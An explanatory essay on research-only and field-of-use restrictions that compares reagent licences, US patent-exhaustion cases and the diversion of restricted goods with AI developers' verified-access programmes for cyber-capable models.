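# Research-Only and Field-of-Use Restrictions as a Gate on Dual-Use AI Capabilities

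## What are research-only and field-of-use restrictions, and what are they for?

Research-only and field-of-use restrictions are conditions a seller sets on what the buyer may do with a product or technology. Sellers of patented inventions, laboratory reagents, software and data have used them for decades. In 2026 the artificial intelligence (AI) companies Anthropic and OpenAI applied similar conditions to models that can help people break into computer systems.

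These restrictions apply to products as different as reagents and AI models. A laboratory that buys a reagent under Life Technologies' *Limited Use Label License No. 358* may use it only for internal research for its own benefit. It may not resell the reagent, use it for commercial quality control or report results to customers for a fee. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts a comparable condition on exploit development (writing code that turns a software flaw into a working attack). Anthropic makes this ability available in its Claude models only to organisations that have shown they are penetration-testing firms or have an in-house "red team", a group whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission.

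A field-of-use restriction lets a buyer or licensee use a product or technology only for a named application, market or type of user. The European Commission's April 2026 guidelines on technology licences give the example of a moulding technology that could make many kinds of plastic product but that its owner licenses only for bottles. A research use only (RUO) restriction is a field-of-use restriction, written as a label or licence term, that permits research and excludes clinical, consumer or commercial use. In a licence, the RUO wording records a promise by the buyer, but on an American diagnostic product the same wording is the maker's statement of what the product is for, and the regulator holds the maker to it.

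### Three purposes

Many restrictions exist so that a seller can charge different customers different prices. Easterbrook (1996) explained the economics in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg, 86 F.3d 1447 (7th Cir. 1996)*, an opinion for a US federal appeals court. ProCD had spent over $10 million compiling more than 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It sold the database on discs to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more, since they could use the listings to build mailing lists. Easterbrook reasoned that if ProCD had charged everyone the same price, that price would have had to be well over $150, and a person who valued the listings at $200 would have stopped buying and lost a $50 benefit.

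Such a scheme works only if the seller can control arbitrage, which means buying in the lower-priced market to use or resell in the higher-priced one. ProCD tried to control it with a licence that limited the consumer discs to non-commercial use. When Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs, formed a company and sold the listings online for less than ProCD charged its commercial customers, the court enforced the licence against him.

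Reagent licences are often restricted for the same commercial reason. Life Technologies directs buyers who want to use its products for more than internal research to its licensing office, and Eurogentec, another supplier, sells licences for purposes other than research. A seller who will lift a restriction for a fee is presumably not worried about the forbidden use. A patent owner may also want to keep licensees out of a market that it serves itself. The European Commission defends field-of-use restrictions partly on this ground, because without them the owner might refuse to license at all or demand a higher royalty.

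Leakage, the total use that escapes a restriction, costs these sellers revenue. The loss grows roughly with the number of customers who evade the restriction and pay the lower price, so a seller can estimate it, budget for it and decide how much to spend on enforcement. Sellers can tolerate modest leakage, though Easterbrook pointed out that enough arbitrage would eliminate the low price altogether.

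Other restrictions keep a product outside a regulatory regime. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates in vitro diagnostic products, the reagents and instruments used to diagnose disease from human specimens. According to FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), a product in the laboratory phase of development is exempt from most regulatory controls if its labelling bears the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." If a doctor uses such a product for a diagnosis anyway, its performance is unproven and its manufacturing controls may be inadequate. The FDA warns of serious consequences for patients who are unaware of this.

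Even so, the FDA looks mainly at the seller. It considers the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the label, which it infers from conduct as well as words. The FDA may treat a product as misbranded if the maker's sales staff routinely call on clinical laboratories that do no research, or if its technicians help such laboratories validate a clinical test. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2013) noted that the final guidance appeared to have dropped every reference to the product's actual use. An exemption can therefore survive some clinical use that the maker neither sought nor supported, although this does not help a patient who is misdiagnosed.

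The stated purpose of the AI restrictions is instead to prevent harm. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws too dangerous for wide release. This skill is a dual-use capability, meaning that it can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI respond with gated access, releasing the capability only to users who pass a check and accept conditions.

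If 5% of a database seller's business customers buy the consumer discs instead, the seller loses about 5% of its business revenue. If criminals hold 5% of the accounts that can write exploits, the damage is not tied to their share of accounts, because one working exploit may work against every machine that runs the flawed software. Most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the AI company and cannot recover their losses through its prices. The acceptable amount of leakage therefore depends on the worst thing that one unapproved user could do. A gate that stops most attempts is well worth having against petty fraud, but even one failure may be too many when the threat is an attack on a power grid.

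### Purpose and hazard

These restrictions mostly distinguish uses by purpose, such as research or commerce, and internal use or sale. A seller who wants to prevent harm needs to know how dangerous a use is, and whether it counts as research or commercial is not a reliable guide to that.

Research and commerce can overlap. In *Madey v. Duke University*, a US appeals court considered when research is exempt from liability for patent infringement. According to UNCTAD's summary, *Madey v. Duke University, 307 F.3d 1351 (Fed. Cir. 2002)* (2020), an act that furthers an institution's "legitimate business" falls outside the exception, whether or not the institution seeks commercial gain. The court limited the exception largely to amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry. Under this test, ordinary university research can count as business.

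Companies can also be research users. Addgene's *Limited Use Label License* for materials from the biotechnology company Promega lets contract research organisations (firms that do research for hire) use the materials for internal research, but requires them to get a commercial licence before using the materials in paid services. LifeSensors' *Limited Use Label License* (2019) counts supplying "a service, information, or data" to an outsider for financial gain as commercial use. Under that wording, a university laboratory that sold test results to a drug company would be a commercial user, while a drug company doing its own experiments might not be. Evrogen, which sells fluorescent proteins, licenses some products for research by anyone and others only for research by academic, non-commercial bodies.

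None of these terms measures danger. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *MicroAmp® 48-Well Base Adaptor*, an accessory that fits a support base for use with a 48-well plate, carries the full research-only warning, and it is hard to think of anything terrible that a person could do with it. Hazard varies independently of purpose, so all four combinations occur:

| | Low hazard | Serious hazard if misused |
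|---|---|---|
| **Research** | A university group uses a research-only reagent to look for a gene linked with a disease | An academic group writes a working exploit for a flaw in widely used software |
| **Commercial** | A software company reviews and patches its own code | A testing firm builds attack tools for a paid job on a client's network |

Under a research-only rule, an academic group could use a model to develop an exploit, but a company could not use it to patch its own code, which is close to the reverse of what a safety rule should do. Anthropic does not use research as its dividing line. All users of its general models can review code for security and patch known issues. Anthropic gives commercial testing firms access for exploit development, while independent researchers can apply only for a lower tier meant for defensive work.

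The rule still has to take some account of purpose, because the danger of a dual-use capability depends on who has it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares two responses to a request for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary version of the model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. A user whose account OpenAI has approved for defensive work gets working code and documentation. Because a defender checking a repair and an intruder trying to break in could send the same request, OpenAI also has to consider who is asking, which systems they are targeting and whether the owner has authorised the work.

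For some activities, a developer doesn't need to ask about the applicant's purpose. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules distinguished "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasoned that ransomware code has little or no legitimate defensive application, so the applicant's purpose hardly matters. The current programme bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. For work that is neither banned nor harmless, the developer has to use purpose as a proxy for hazard. The proxy is imperfect because a penetration tester can lie convincingly about the job, or can be honest and still lose control of a tool.

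### Hosted access, weights and classifiers

A developer's ability to hold users to a permitted purpose depends on what it gives them. A trained AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer that hands them over therefore has about as much control over their use as a reagent supplier has after delivery, and users can also copy the weights at almost no cost.

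With hosted access, the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model, and they receive only the answers. The developer can therefore screen each request, and it can change the terms of service or cut off a customer without having to recover copies of the weights.

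Safeguard classifiers do much of the screening. They are separate models that read requests and answers and block those in a forbidden category. Developers also train the main model to refuse certain tasks, and they can relax either layer for an approved customer. OpenAI makes its classifiers refuse less often for vetted defenders, and it trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber chiefly to be more permissive about security work, without expecting it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5. In that case, the approved customer mostly gains access to skills that the ordinary model already has but is blocked from using.

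Making a classifier stricter stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Gated access lets developers keep strict limits for the public while loosening them for people they have vetted.

### The four parts of a gate

A gate on a product or capability has four parts, in order: permitted use, vetting, technical control and enforcement. Sellers of ordinary goods often do almost nothing for one or two of them.

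The **permitted use** under the licence from Life Technologies, a reagent supplier, is internal research, which excludes resale and paid services. Anthropic's approval similarly covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and work for customers needs a separate approval. The reasons probably differ. Life Technologies keeps the market in paid services for itself or its licensees. When Anthropic approves a firm to serve clients, it requires that the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output, which suggests a concern with who directs the capability.

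**Vetting** means checking who an applicant is, where they work and what they intend to do before granting access. The label licence on a reagent involves no vetting, because the buyer accepts the terms by buying. Fisher Scientific's *License/Acknowledgement Form for Prescription (Rx) Medical Devices* (2019) requires the customer to file a copy of the relevant licence or sign a statement that the devices are for non-clinical purposes only. A dishonest customer can still sign the statement, so the form deters carelessness better than deceit. Anthropic asks a testing firm for its business registration and for evidence that it can check with a third party, such as an accreditation.

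**Technical control** makes a prohibited use difficult to carry out. ProCD's software displayed the licence on the screen and would not run until the user accepted it. This secured Zeidenberg's agreement but did not stop him from selling the listings. Hosted AI allows more technical control. At Anthropic, an administrator assigns the approved access to a particular workspace or role, and the classifiers are relaxed only there. The tier that covers exploit development allows up to 75 users. On the developer console, an organisation that exceeds this limit loses the access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

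**Enforcement** means detecting a breach and acting on it. The most important breach here is diversion, which means transferring a restricted product or access from an approved user to an unapproved one, or using it outside the permitted field. ProCD could easily detect Zeidenberg's breach because he advertised on the open internet, but a reagent supplier can't observe a customer's laboratory so easily. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access if it finds any. Some customers with an exemption work under zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not keep their prompts and outputs and so lacks this source of evidence.

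Sellers of goods may also have no legal claim against a person they detect breaking a restriction. Zeidenberg had accepted ProCD's terms himself, but a downstream user, who gets the product or its benefit from the approved buyer, has no agreement with the original seller. Under the rule of patent exhaustion, an authorised sale also ends the patent owner's patent rights over the item sold.

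## Whom does a use restriction bind after the sale?

A seller in the United States can try to enforce a use restriction through a contract or a patent. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but a patent owner can sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without authority. Sellers have therefore tried for more than a century to enforce their restrictions through patents, so that the restrictions would also bind a product's later owners.

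Under the rule of patent exhaustion, the Supreme Court has mostly refused to let patent owners use their patents to enforce use restrictions after an authorised sale. The owner can enforce the restriction only against the first buyer, under their contract. If a licensed manufacturer sells outside its permitted field, however, the sale is not authorised, and the owner can sue both the manufacturer and any customer who knowingly took part in that sale for patent infringement.

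### Sales outside a licence

The leading case on field-of-use licences, *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), concerned amplifier patents. According to Brandeis's opinion for the Supreme Court, a pool of patent owners divided the uses of the patents into fields. It gave two companies exclusive licences for the commercial field, which included sound equipment for cinemas. About fifty manufacturers got non-exclusive licences for the home field, which meant radio reception by amateurs, experimenters and ordinary listeners.

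American Transformer Company, one of the fifty, made amplifiers for cinema use anyway and sold them to General Talking Pictures, which leased equipment to cinemas. Both companies knew that the licence did not cover such sales and, according to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's first opinion in the case, deliberately disregarded notices of the restriction. Brandeis treated the sale as though the manufacturer had no licence, so the manufacturer had infringed the patents. The buyer had infringed them too, because it knew the facts and was therefore in no better position than if it had built the amplifiers itself without permission.

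Justice Black, dissenting, pointed out that these were standard amplifiers, usable in many fields. He argued that if General Talking Pictures had bought them and then decided not to put them in cinemas, the companies' state of mind at the time of the sale could not have made them infringers. His objection applies to any dual-use product, since the product itself does not show which field it is for. Under the majority's rule, liability depends on what the licence allowed and what the buyer knew, so a patent owner suing a customer needs evidence of both. By Black's account, General Talking Pictures faced an injunction and triple damages under this rule.

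Brandeis did not decide what would have happened if the manufacturer had kept to its licence and a customer had later broken the restriction. He also declined to decide whether a notice attached to a device could bind someone who bought it in the ordinary way.

### Authorised sales

The U.S. Supreme Court briefly let sellers attach conditions to patented goods. In 1912 it upheld a licence that let buyers use the A. B. Dick Company's mimeograph machines only with the company's own ink, paper and other supplies. It overruled that decision in 1917, in a case about film projectors. Justice Thomas recounted this history in *Quanta Computer, Inc., et al. v. LG Electronics, Inc* (2008), where the Court considered whether a patent owner could get a similar result by sending customers a notice.

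LG Electronics owned patents on ways for a computer to manage its memory and data traffic, and licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used them. A separate agreement required Intel to tell its customers that they had no licence to combine those chips with other companies' parts. Quanta, a computer manufacturer, received the notice but built such computers anyway, and LG sued it for infringement.

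LG relied on the amplifier case and lost in a unanimous decision. Its licence let Intel sell to anyone, including customers who intended to add other companies' parts. Neither side claimed that Intel had failed to give the notice, and even a breach of the separate agreement would not have ended Intel's licence. Intel's sales were therefore authorised, and they exhausted LG's patent rights over the chips. To get the same result as in the amplifier case, LG would have had to limit Intel's own right to sell, because notice to the customers was not enough.

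LG also argued that exhaustion could not apply to method patents. The Court rejected this because a patent owner could then escape exhaustion by describing a machine as a method in the patent.

*Quanta* left open the possibility that a seller could enforce a restriction if it stated the restriction clearly and the buyer agreed to it. Since 1992 the Federal Circuit, the specialised appeals court for patent cases, had let patent owners enforce such restrictions by suing for infringement. Lexmark, which makes toner cartridges for laser printers, relied on this rule. It sold cartridges at roughly 20% off to customers who signed a contract to use them once and give the empties only to Lexmark. A microchip on each cartridge was meant to prevent reuse, but companies that refill cartridges acquired the empties and bypassed the chip. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so it sued them for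 patent infringement.

In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, Roberts (2017) held for the Supreme Court that Lexmark exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge upon selling it, however clear the restriction. The Federal Circuit had reasoned that a sale normally gives the buyer full authority to use the item, but that the seller can withhold some of that authority. Roberts replied that the buyer's right to use the item comes from owning it. A patent adds only the power to exclude others, and because the sale ends that power, the seller has no authority left to withhold.

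Roberts also gave a practical reason for the rule, using the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars. The shop can operate because it only has to know that its customers own their cars. If the makers of a car's thousands of parts kept patent rights after the first sale, the shop would have to protect itself against lawsuits from companies it had never dealt with. The rule protects a laboratory that buys a second-hand instrument in the same way.

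### A restricted licence and a restricted sale

Suppose that a company owns a US patent on an enzyme and wants people to use it only for research. It can license a manufacturer to make the enzyme and sell it for research. Or it can make the enzyme itself and sell it to laboratories that promise to use it only for research. Roberts worked through a similar example, in which a computer developer licenses a manufacturer to sell only for non-commercial use. Applied to the enzyme, his reasoning gives these results:

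| What happens | Who infringes the patent? | Who has broken a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted licence:** the manufacturer sells to a clinic for diagnosis, and both know that the licence forbids it | The manufacturer and the clinic | The manufacturer |
| **Restricted licence:** the manufacturer sells to a laboratory that promises research use, and the laboratory uses the enzyme for diagnosis | Nobody | The laboratory |
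| **Restricted licence:** the same laboratory resells the enzyme to a clinic, having promised not to | Nobody | The laboratory, but not the clinic |
| **Restricted sale:** the company sells to a laboratory that promises research use, and the laboratory uses the enzyme for diagnosis | Nobody | The laboratory |
| **Restricted sale:** the same laboratory resells the enzyme to a clinic, having promised not to | Nobody | The laboratory, but not the clinic |

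These results are odd if the aim is to protect patients. A clinic infringes the patent if it buys the enzyme from a rule-breaking manufacturer, but not if it buys from a rule-breaking laboratory, even if it knows just as much and uses the enzyme in the same way. The cases differ because exhaustion exists to keep goods tradeable, regardless of how dangerous a particular use is.

The law is less clear if the clinic in the first row did not know about the restriction. Roberts wrote that the patent owner in the amplifier case could sue the purchaser only because the purchaser had taken part in the licensee's infringement, which suggests that an innocent buyer is safe. But he also wrote that an unauthorised sale cannot exhaust the patent owner's rights, which suggests that the patent still covers the item no matter who holds it.

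A laboratory that makes the enzyme in-house has no authorised sale to rely on, and the narrow research exemption left after *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) is unlikely to help it. In a law journal article, Boyle warned that the lack of a clear exemption might be discouraging basic research. She noted that members of Congress had believed a robust exemption already existed when they considered writing one into law.

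US patent law therefore treats a researcher who makes a patented invention without permission much more strictly than it treats almost anyone who buys one. A research-only licence to make the enzyme protects a university from the patent owner, because it grants permission the university would otherwise lack. But the licence does much less to keep the enzyme among researchers once somebody has sold it.

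### The contract with the first buyer

After an authorised sale, the seller can still enforce the buyer's promises, but with weaker remedies. *The Damaging Myth of Patent Exhaustion* (O'Connor, 2020) notes that sellers who limit use by contract cannot get the property remedies normally available for infringement, such as injunctions and enhanced damages. Lexmark's customers had promised not to pass on their empty toner cartridges, so Lexmark could in principle have sued them for breach, but each claim would have been against a customer over a used cartridge.

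A seller may be unable to hold even its direct customer to a purpose if it never obtained the right promise. This happened in *Integrated Genomics v. Gerngross*. Judge Rovner wrote for the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit that Integrated Genomics licensed genetic sequence data on a common yeast to Tillman Gerngross, a bioengineering professor at Dartmouth College, at an academic rate in 2002. He did not disclose that he meant to use the data in a private business. Courthouse News reported that he had co-founded GlycoFi to make yeasts produce human proteins and wanted the data to "save a few weeks here or there".

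Gabriel, Kacedon and Paul (2011), in *Licensors Should Explicitly Restrict Use in License and Preserve Evidence of Negotiations*, described how little Integrated Genomics had done to protect itself when it sold data to Gerngross for $5,000. Gerngross refused to sign a written agreement, and the only document was a letter he drafted himself, agreeing to limits on publishing the data. He later loaded the data onto GlycoFi's computers. Around the same time Integrated Genomics learned of his connection with GlycoFi, yet in 2003 it sent him updated data without charging more or adding any restriction. Merck bought GlycoFi for $400 million in 2006. Integrated Genomics then demanded compensation from Merck and, when Merck refused, sued Gerngross for fraud and breach of the letter.

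Integrated Genomics lost on both claims. Gerngross had promised not to publish the data, but the court held that publishing means disclosing to the public, so giving the data to a private company did not count. To prove fraud, Integrated Genomics needed clear and convincing evidence that he had misled it and that it would have charged him more if it had known the truth. But it had never asked whether he had a commercial affiliation, its evidence about what it charged commercial customers was mixed, and it had been short of money and keen to sell. The appeals court affirmed the judgment for Gerngross in February 2011, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Integrated Genomics, Inc. v. Tillman Gerngross* (2011) confirms.

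Integrated Genomics would have had a much better case with one question before the sale and one sentence in the letter. But its complaint was that it had charged too little, so the most natural remedy would still have been the difference between the academic and commercial fees. That may satisfy a seller that uses restrictions to charge different prices. If the restricted thing were dangerous and the buyer's misuse had hurt somebody, the same remedy would repay the seller a licence fee and do nothing for the victim.

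### Disputed points and foreign law

Under settled US law, an authorised sale ends the patent rights over the item sold, whatever restriction the seller stated, but the seller may still have a claim in contract. The law firm Banner Witcoff (2018) listed questions that the *Lexmark* decision left open, including how to tell a sale from a lease, how far sellers can enforce restrictions through contract law after a sale, and when a licensee's sale counts as authorised.

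The difference between a sale and a lease may matter most, because a seller could try to avoid exhaustion by calling every transaction a lease or licence and claiming to keep ownership. Roberts allowed restrictions on licensees because a licence to make or sell an invention does not pass title to a product. But if a customer pays once and keeps the item for good, a court might well treat the transaction as a sale, even if the invoice calls it a "licence".

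Scholars also disagree about why exhaustion exists. Roberts traced it to the common law's old hostility to sellers controlling goods after parting with them. O'Connor disputes the usual history. Duffy and Hynes think exhaustion exists to stop intellectual property law from encroaching on general commercial law. *The Interaction of Exhaustion and the General Law*, a reply to them, defends the link with the common law. If exhaustion only limits patents and copyright, courts could still use ordinary contract law to enforce whatever the parties agreed. If it reflects a wider hostility to restraints on goods, courts have more reason to be suspicious of the contracts too.

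A supplier that ships restricted goods abroad can't assume that its restriction has the same effect there as at home, because other countries have their own rules. In a US case from 1890, a German manufacturer had the right to make lamp burners in Germany, but a retailer who imported them into the United States still needed permission from the holders of the US patent. In *Lexmark* the majority held that a patent owner's own sale abroad exhausts its US patent. Justice Ginsburg dissented on this point because a US patent gives no protection abroad, and she added that patent protections, unlike copyright protections, are not harmonised across countries.

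### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Exhaustion requires the transfer of an item. A customer with hosted access to an AI model buys a service and gets no copy of the weights. Rantanen pointed out that the *Lexmark* opinion concerns sales of products and does not settle what role patents will play when a company licenses a good or service instead.

This gap probably matters little for hosted models, because the developer doesn't need a patent to enforce its restrictions. It has a contract with each account holder and can end the service if it finds a breach. Lexmark had to identify the companies refilling its cartridges and then persuade a court to stop them. An AI developer can close an account without going to court first, and a customer who thinks the decision was wrong has to challenge it.

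The contract still does not bind outsiders. If an approved testing firm uses a model to write an exploit and passes it to someone else, the recipient has promised the developer nothing. The developer can suspend the firm, but the developer has no more control over the exploit than Lexmark had over its empty cartridges. A thief who logs in with a customer's password has made no promise either. The developer can block the login once it notices, and the thief may be committing a crime, but the terms of service add little protection.

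A research-only licence on downloadable weights can bind a person who accepts it. If that person posts a copy elsewhere, the next user may get the weights without accepting any terms. The developer will struggle to bring a contract claim against that user because the two have no contract.

Copyright might fill this gap, since it can be enforced against people who have no contract with the owner. Roberts described copyright's counterpart to patent exhaustion, under which a copyright owner who sells a lawfully made copy can no longer stop the buyer from reselling it. The rule covers only the copy sold and gives the buyer no right to make more. Patent exhaustion has a similar limit, which LG tried to use in *Quanta*. LG argued that Quanta made a new patented article when it combined the chips with other parts. The U.S. Supreme Court found that Quanta had not, because the chips already embodied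 the invention and the added parts were standard.

This limit matters for model weights because they spread by copying. Someone who sends a file of weights to another person over the internet usually keeps it too. If copyright protects the weights, a developer could therefore have a claim against people who copy them without permission, including people who never saw the licence.

It is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights. In the United States, copyright protects works with a human author, and an automated training process sets the weights. A developer could argue that its staff shaped the weights by choosing the training data and designing the process. The objection is that the staff chose how to produce the weights but not the weights themselves. If a court accepted that objection, the developer could rely only on its contract, which binds only the people who accepted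 the licence.

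## How well have research-only labels kept goods out of other markets?

A seller can rarely sue the people who get restricted goods from its customers, so a restriction holds mainly where breaking it isn't worth the trouble. Labels have worked poorly where a product was worth far more outside its permitted market. Dentists bought a plastic priced for factories, clinical laboratories have built patient tests from research reagents, and people now inject themselves with peptides (short chains of amino acids) labeled for research only.

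### Industrial plastic in dentures

Manufacturers used the plastic methyl methacrylate for aeroplane windows, and dentists used it for dentures. Berge (1946), in *Cartels*, described how two chemical companies, DuPont and Rohm and Haas, controlled it and divided its uses into an industrial field and a dental one. Berge ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, so he wrote as the companies' opponent, but he quoted their group's own letters.

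At the time of their indictment, the companies charged industrial users 85 cents a pound and dental users $45. Macmillan's *Price Discrimination*, a textbook chapter, gives the dental price as $22. By either figure, dentists paid at least 25 times as much as factories. According to the chapter, industrial buyers had many substitutes for this plastic, while denture makers had few. The cheap grade was in effect sold for industrial use only, much as a research-only reagent is sold for research only.

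According to Berge, dentists soon learned that both grades were the same material and began to buy from industrial users. According to Macmillan, the dental grade was slightly different, and resellers bought the industrial plastic and converted it. The companies called this trade bootlegging.

In March 1940 the Vernon-Benshoff Company, a Pittsburgh firm in the same group, suggested to Rohm and Haas that, if the federal food and drug law covered dentures, the makers could add a trace of arsenic or lead to the industrial powder but not the dental one. Officials might then confiscate every bootleg unit in the country. Vernon-Benshoff thought a millionth of one per cent might be enough, too little to affect the moulding or anyone's health. Rohm and Haas replied six days later that this would be "a very fine method of controlling the bootleg situation" and promised to ask its development department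 about a suitable ingredient.

Under the plan, the government would have enforced a price difference set by the companies. Berge says the companies never carried it out. According to Macmillan, Rohm and Haas's legal department rejected the idea, and the company planted a rumour that the industrial plastic contained arsenic. A rumour costs little to spread and leaves the product unchanged, but it works only while buyers believe it.

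Vernon-Benshoff had also looked for an additive that would make the industrial plastic physically unsuitable for dentures. It asked a Dr Johnson for something that would interfere with distilling the plastic's basic ingredient or slow its hardening. He could think of nothing that would do this without also spoiling the powder's clarity or the way it moulded.

DuPont faced the same problem that year with a pigment that suited both paint and textiles. It wanted to sell the pigment for paint without disturbing the price of textile dyes. Its chemists, some working with another dye maker, considered adding ground glass, compounds that would weaken the cloth, and substances that would make the cloth irritate the skin. They worried that grit would also damage the paint. One chemist expected that another additive, meant to discolour bleached cloth, would hurt the paint trade at least as much as textile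 printing.

The closer two uses of a product are technically, the harder it is to make the product unfit for one but not the other. AI developers have a similar difficulty with safeguard classifiers when a defender's request looks like an attacker's.

### When diversion pays

Diversion pays when the price gap exceeds the cost of conversion plus the expected penalty:

*P*₂ − *P*₁ > *k* + *qF*

Let *P*₁ be the price per pound in the permitted market, *P*₂ the price in the forbidden one, *k* the cost of converting and moving a pound, *q* the chance that the diverter is caught, and *F* the penalty per pound. A dentist who diverts a pound spends *P*₁ + *k* + *qF* on average, instead of *P*₂, so diversion saves money on average when *P*₁ + *k* + *qF* < *P*₂.

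Neither Berge nor Macmillan gives the conversion cost or the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that conversion cost $5 a pound and a buyer who diverted 1,000 pounds had a 5% chance of paying a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty would be $500, or 50 cents a pound.

| | If the dental price was $22 | If the dental price was $45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price gap per pound** | $21.15 | $44.15 |
| **Conversion cost plus expected penalty** | $5.50 | $5.50 |
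| **Gain per diverted pound** | $15.65 | $38.65 |
| **Total penalty that would remove the gain, at a 5% risk** | $323,000 | $783,000 |

Diversion is easily profitable at either dental price. A reseller would keep only part of the gain because it would have to undercut the official dental price, but even at $11 a pound it would clear $4.65. Stopping the trade at the lower dental price would take a penalty more than 30 times the assumed one, because only 5% of diverters would ever pay it. The real penalty was probably small, since a dentist who bought from a factory had no contract with the makers.

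This condition predicts whether one buyer will divert goods, but total leakage also depends on how many others can do the same. McAfee (2006), in *Pricing*, assumes that each further unit costs more to move between markets than the last. Buyers then divert goods until the cost of moving one more unit equals the price gap. Leakage stops early if a few dentists know a friendly factory manager and the rest would have to search for one. It can grow very large if a reseller will serve anybody, because the cost then hardly rises with volume.

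A seller that cares only about revenue can respond by narrowing the price gap between markets. In McAfee's model, it multiplies the markup it would otherwise charge in each market by 1 + (1 + *η*)*s*, where *s* is the outflow as a share of local demand (negative in the market that receives the goods) and *η* is the percentage by which diversion grows when the price gap widens by 1%. If *η* is 1 and the outflow equals 10% of demand in the cheap market, the seller raises its markup there by a fifth. If the inflow is also 10% of demand in the expensive market, the seller cuts its markup there by a fifth.

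A seller that restricts a product because it is dangerous can't solve the problem this way. People divert such a product because the harmful use is valuable to them, and the seller does not set that value.

Sellers can also try to raise the cost or risk of diversion, but a label alone may do little to raise either. McAfee admits to selling textbooks he received free on condition that he not resell them, and he mentions companies that shave the words "professor's desk copy" off such books. Macmillan describes a case where marking works better. The drug company GSK sends red Combivir pills to Africa and sells white ones in Europe at a higher price. If its detectives find red pills in Europe, they know a distributor has broken its agreement, and they can identify the distributor from the bar codes on the packets. The marking raises the risk of diversion because GSK checks for it and has an agreement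 to enforce.

### Research reagents in clinical tests

In diagnostics, the main gain from diverting research-only products is probably avoiding regulation. Malone's *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation* reports that many clinical laboratories use these products in laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. The reagent maker saves the expense of seeking clearance, and the laboratory gets a product that may be unavailable in cleared form. The FDA has long condemned the practice.

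The agency's 2013 guidance allows the research-only label on diagnostics in early development and on tools for research with other goals, such as finding a gene linked with a disease. A diagnostic in later product testing carries a separate label, "For Investigational Use Only."

A 2011 draft of the guidance appeared to hold sellers more responsible for their customers' conduct than the final version did. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article* reports that the draft troubled diagnostics companies because it seemed to require them to police what laboratories did. *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only* (Mullen and Gibbs, 2013) notes that most of the draft's restrictions matched what many companies already did. The dispute was therefore probably about a few provisions, including those on a seller's knowledge.

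In August 2013 a member of Congress introduced a bill to limit the FDA's power over sales to users known to disregard the label. RAPS reported that the bill had not passed the House when the FDA issued the final guidance that November. By then the FDA had removed the draft's language about sellers who merely know of clinical use.

Suppose two makers sell the same reagent to the same hospital laboratory, and both know the laboratory tests patients with it. The first maker's leaflet gives only mixing proportions and incubation times, which the FDA generally accepts as consistent with research use. The second maker's leaflet also explains what a high reading means for a patient. The FDA treats that explanation as evidence that the maker intends clinical use, so it is much more likely to find the second maker's product misbranded and adulterated.

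The FDA looks beyond the label to the product's design, its advertising and any workshops that present clinical uses without a proper warning. It also counts against a maker any promotion suggesting that a laboratory could validate the test itself and then offer it to patients. Some makers previously sold a product as an "analyte specific reagent", a category that the FDA regulates separately and that laboratories can use as an ingredient in clinical tests. If such a maker changes the label to research-only but keeps marketing to the same clinical laboratories, the FDA is likely to conclude that the new label doesn't match the maker's intent.

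Some makers ask customers to certify that they will follow the research-only label. The FDA counts this as one factor in the maker's favour, but it does not excuse the maker's own conduct. This caution seems justified, because a maker and a laboratory can both profit from a promise that neither expects the laboratory to keep.

The guidance is non-binding, and the FDA still lists it as final. It gives makers a good reason to avoid promoting clinical use but little reason to find out how common that use is.

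### Peptides sold as research chemicals

Peptide sellers use the research-only label as cover. Retatrutide is an experimental weight-loss drug that Eli Lilly is testing. The FDA had not approved it for any use outside clinical trials when Whoriskey (2026) described the peptide trade in *The "Miracle Drug" and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen. In June 2023 Lilly announced that, in a trial of 338 overweight adults, those on the highest dose lost an average of 24% of their body weight in 48 weeks. Within months, hundreds of merchants were offering retatrutide to Americans.

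The trade is profitable because ordinary customers cannot legally buy the drug at any price. Converting the research product for personal use also costs very little. One user described buying freeze-dried powder from a research supplier and mixing it at home with sterile water from Amazon.

The sellers warn on their websites that the products are "for research use only" and "not for human or animal consumption", but they use social media influencers as sales affiliates, who demonstrate injections, discuss doses and link to the websites. Users call the drug "ratatouille" or "GLP-3", which helps them get past the platforms' filters. A research director at LegitScript, a company that monitors online merchants, told Whoriskey that very few companies were really selling these products for research.

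Buyers have little protection if something goes wrong. Finnrick, a company that tests peptides for consumers, rated 71 of 179 retatrutide vendors "poor", "bad" or "fraud". The FDA received 10 reports of adverse events linked to retatrutide in 2025 and 26 in the first five months of 2026, of which 11 involved hospital treatment. These reports show that people are taking the product despite the label, but they do not prove that it caused the illnesses, and more people were probably using it by 2026.

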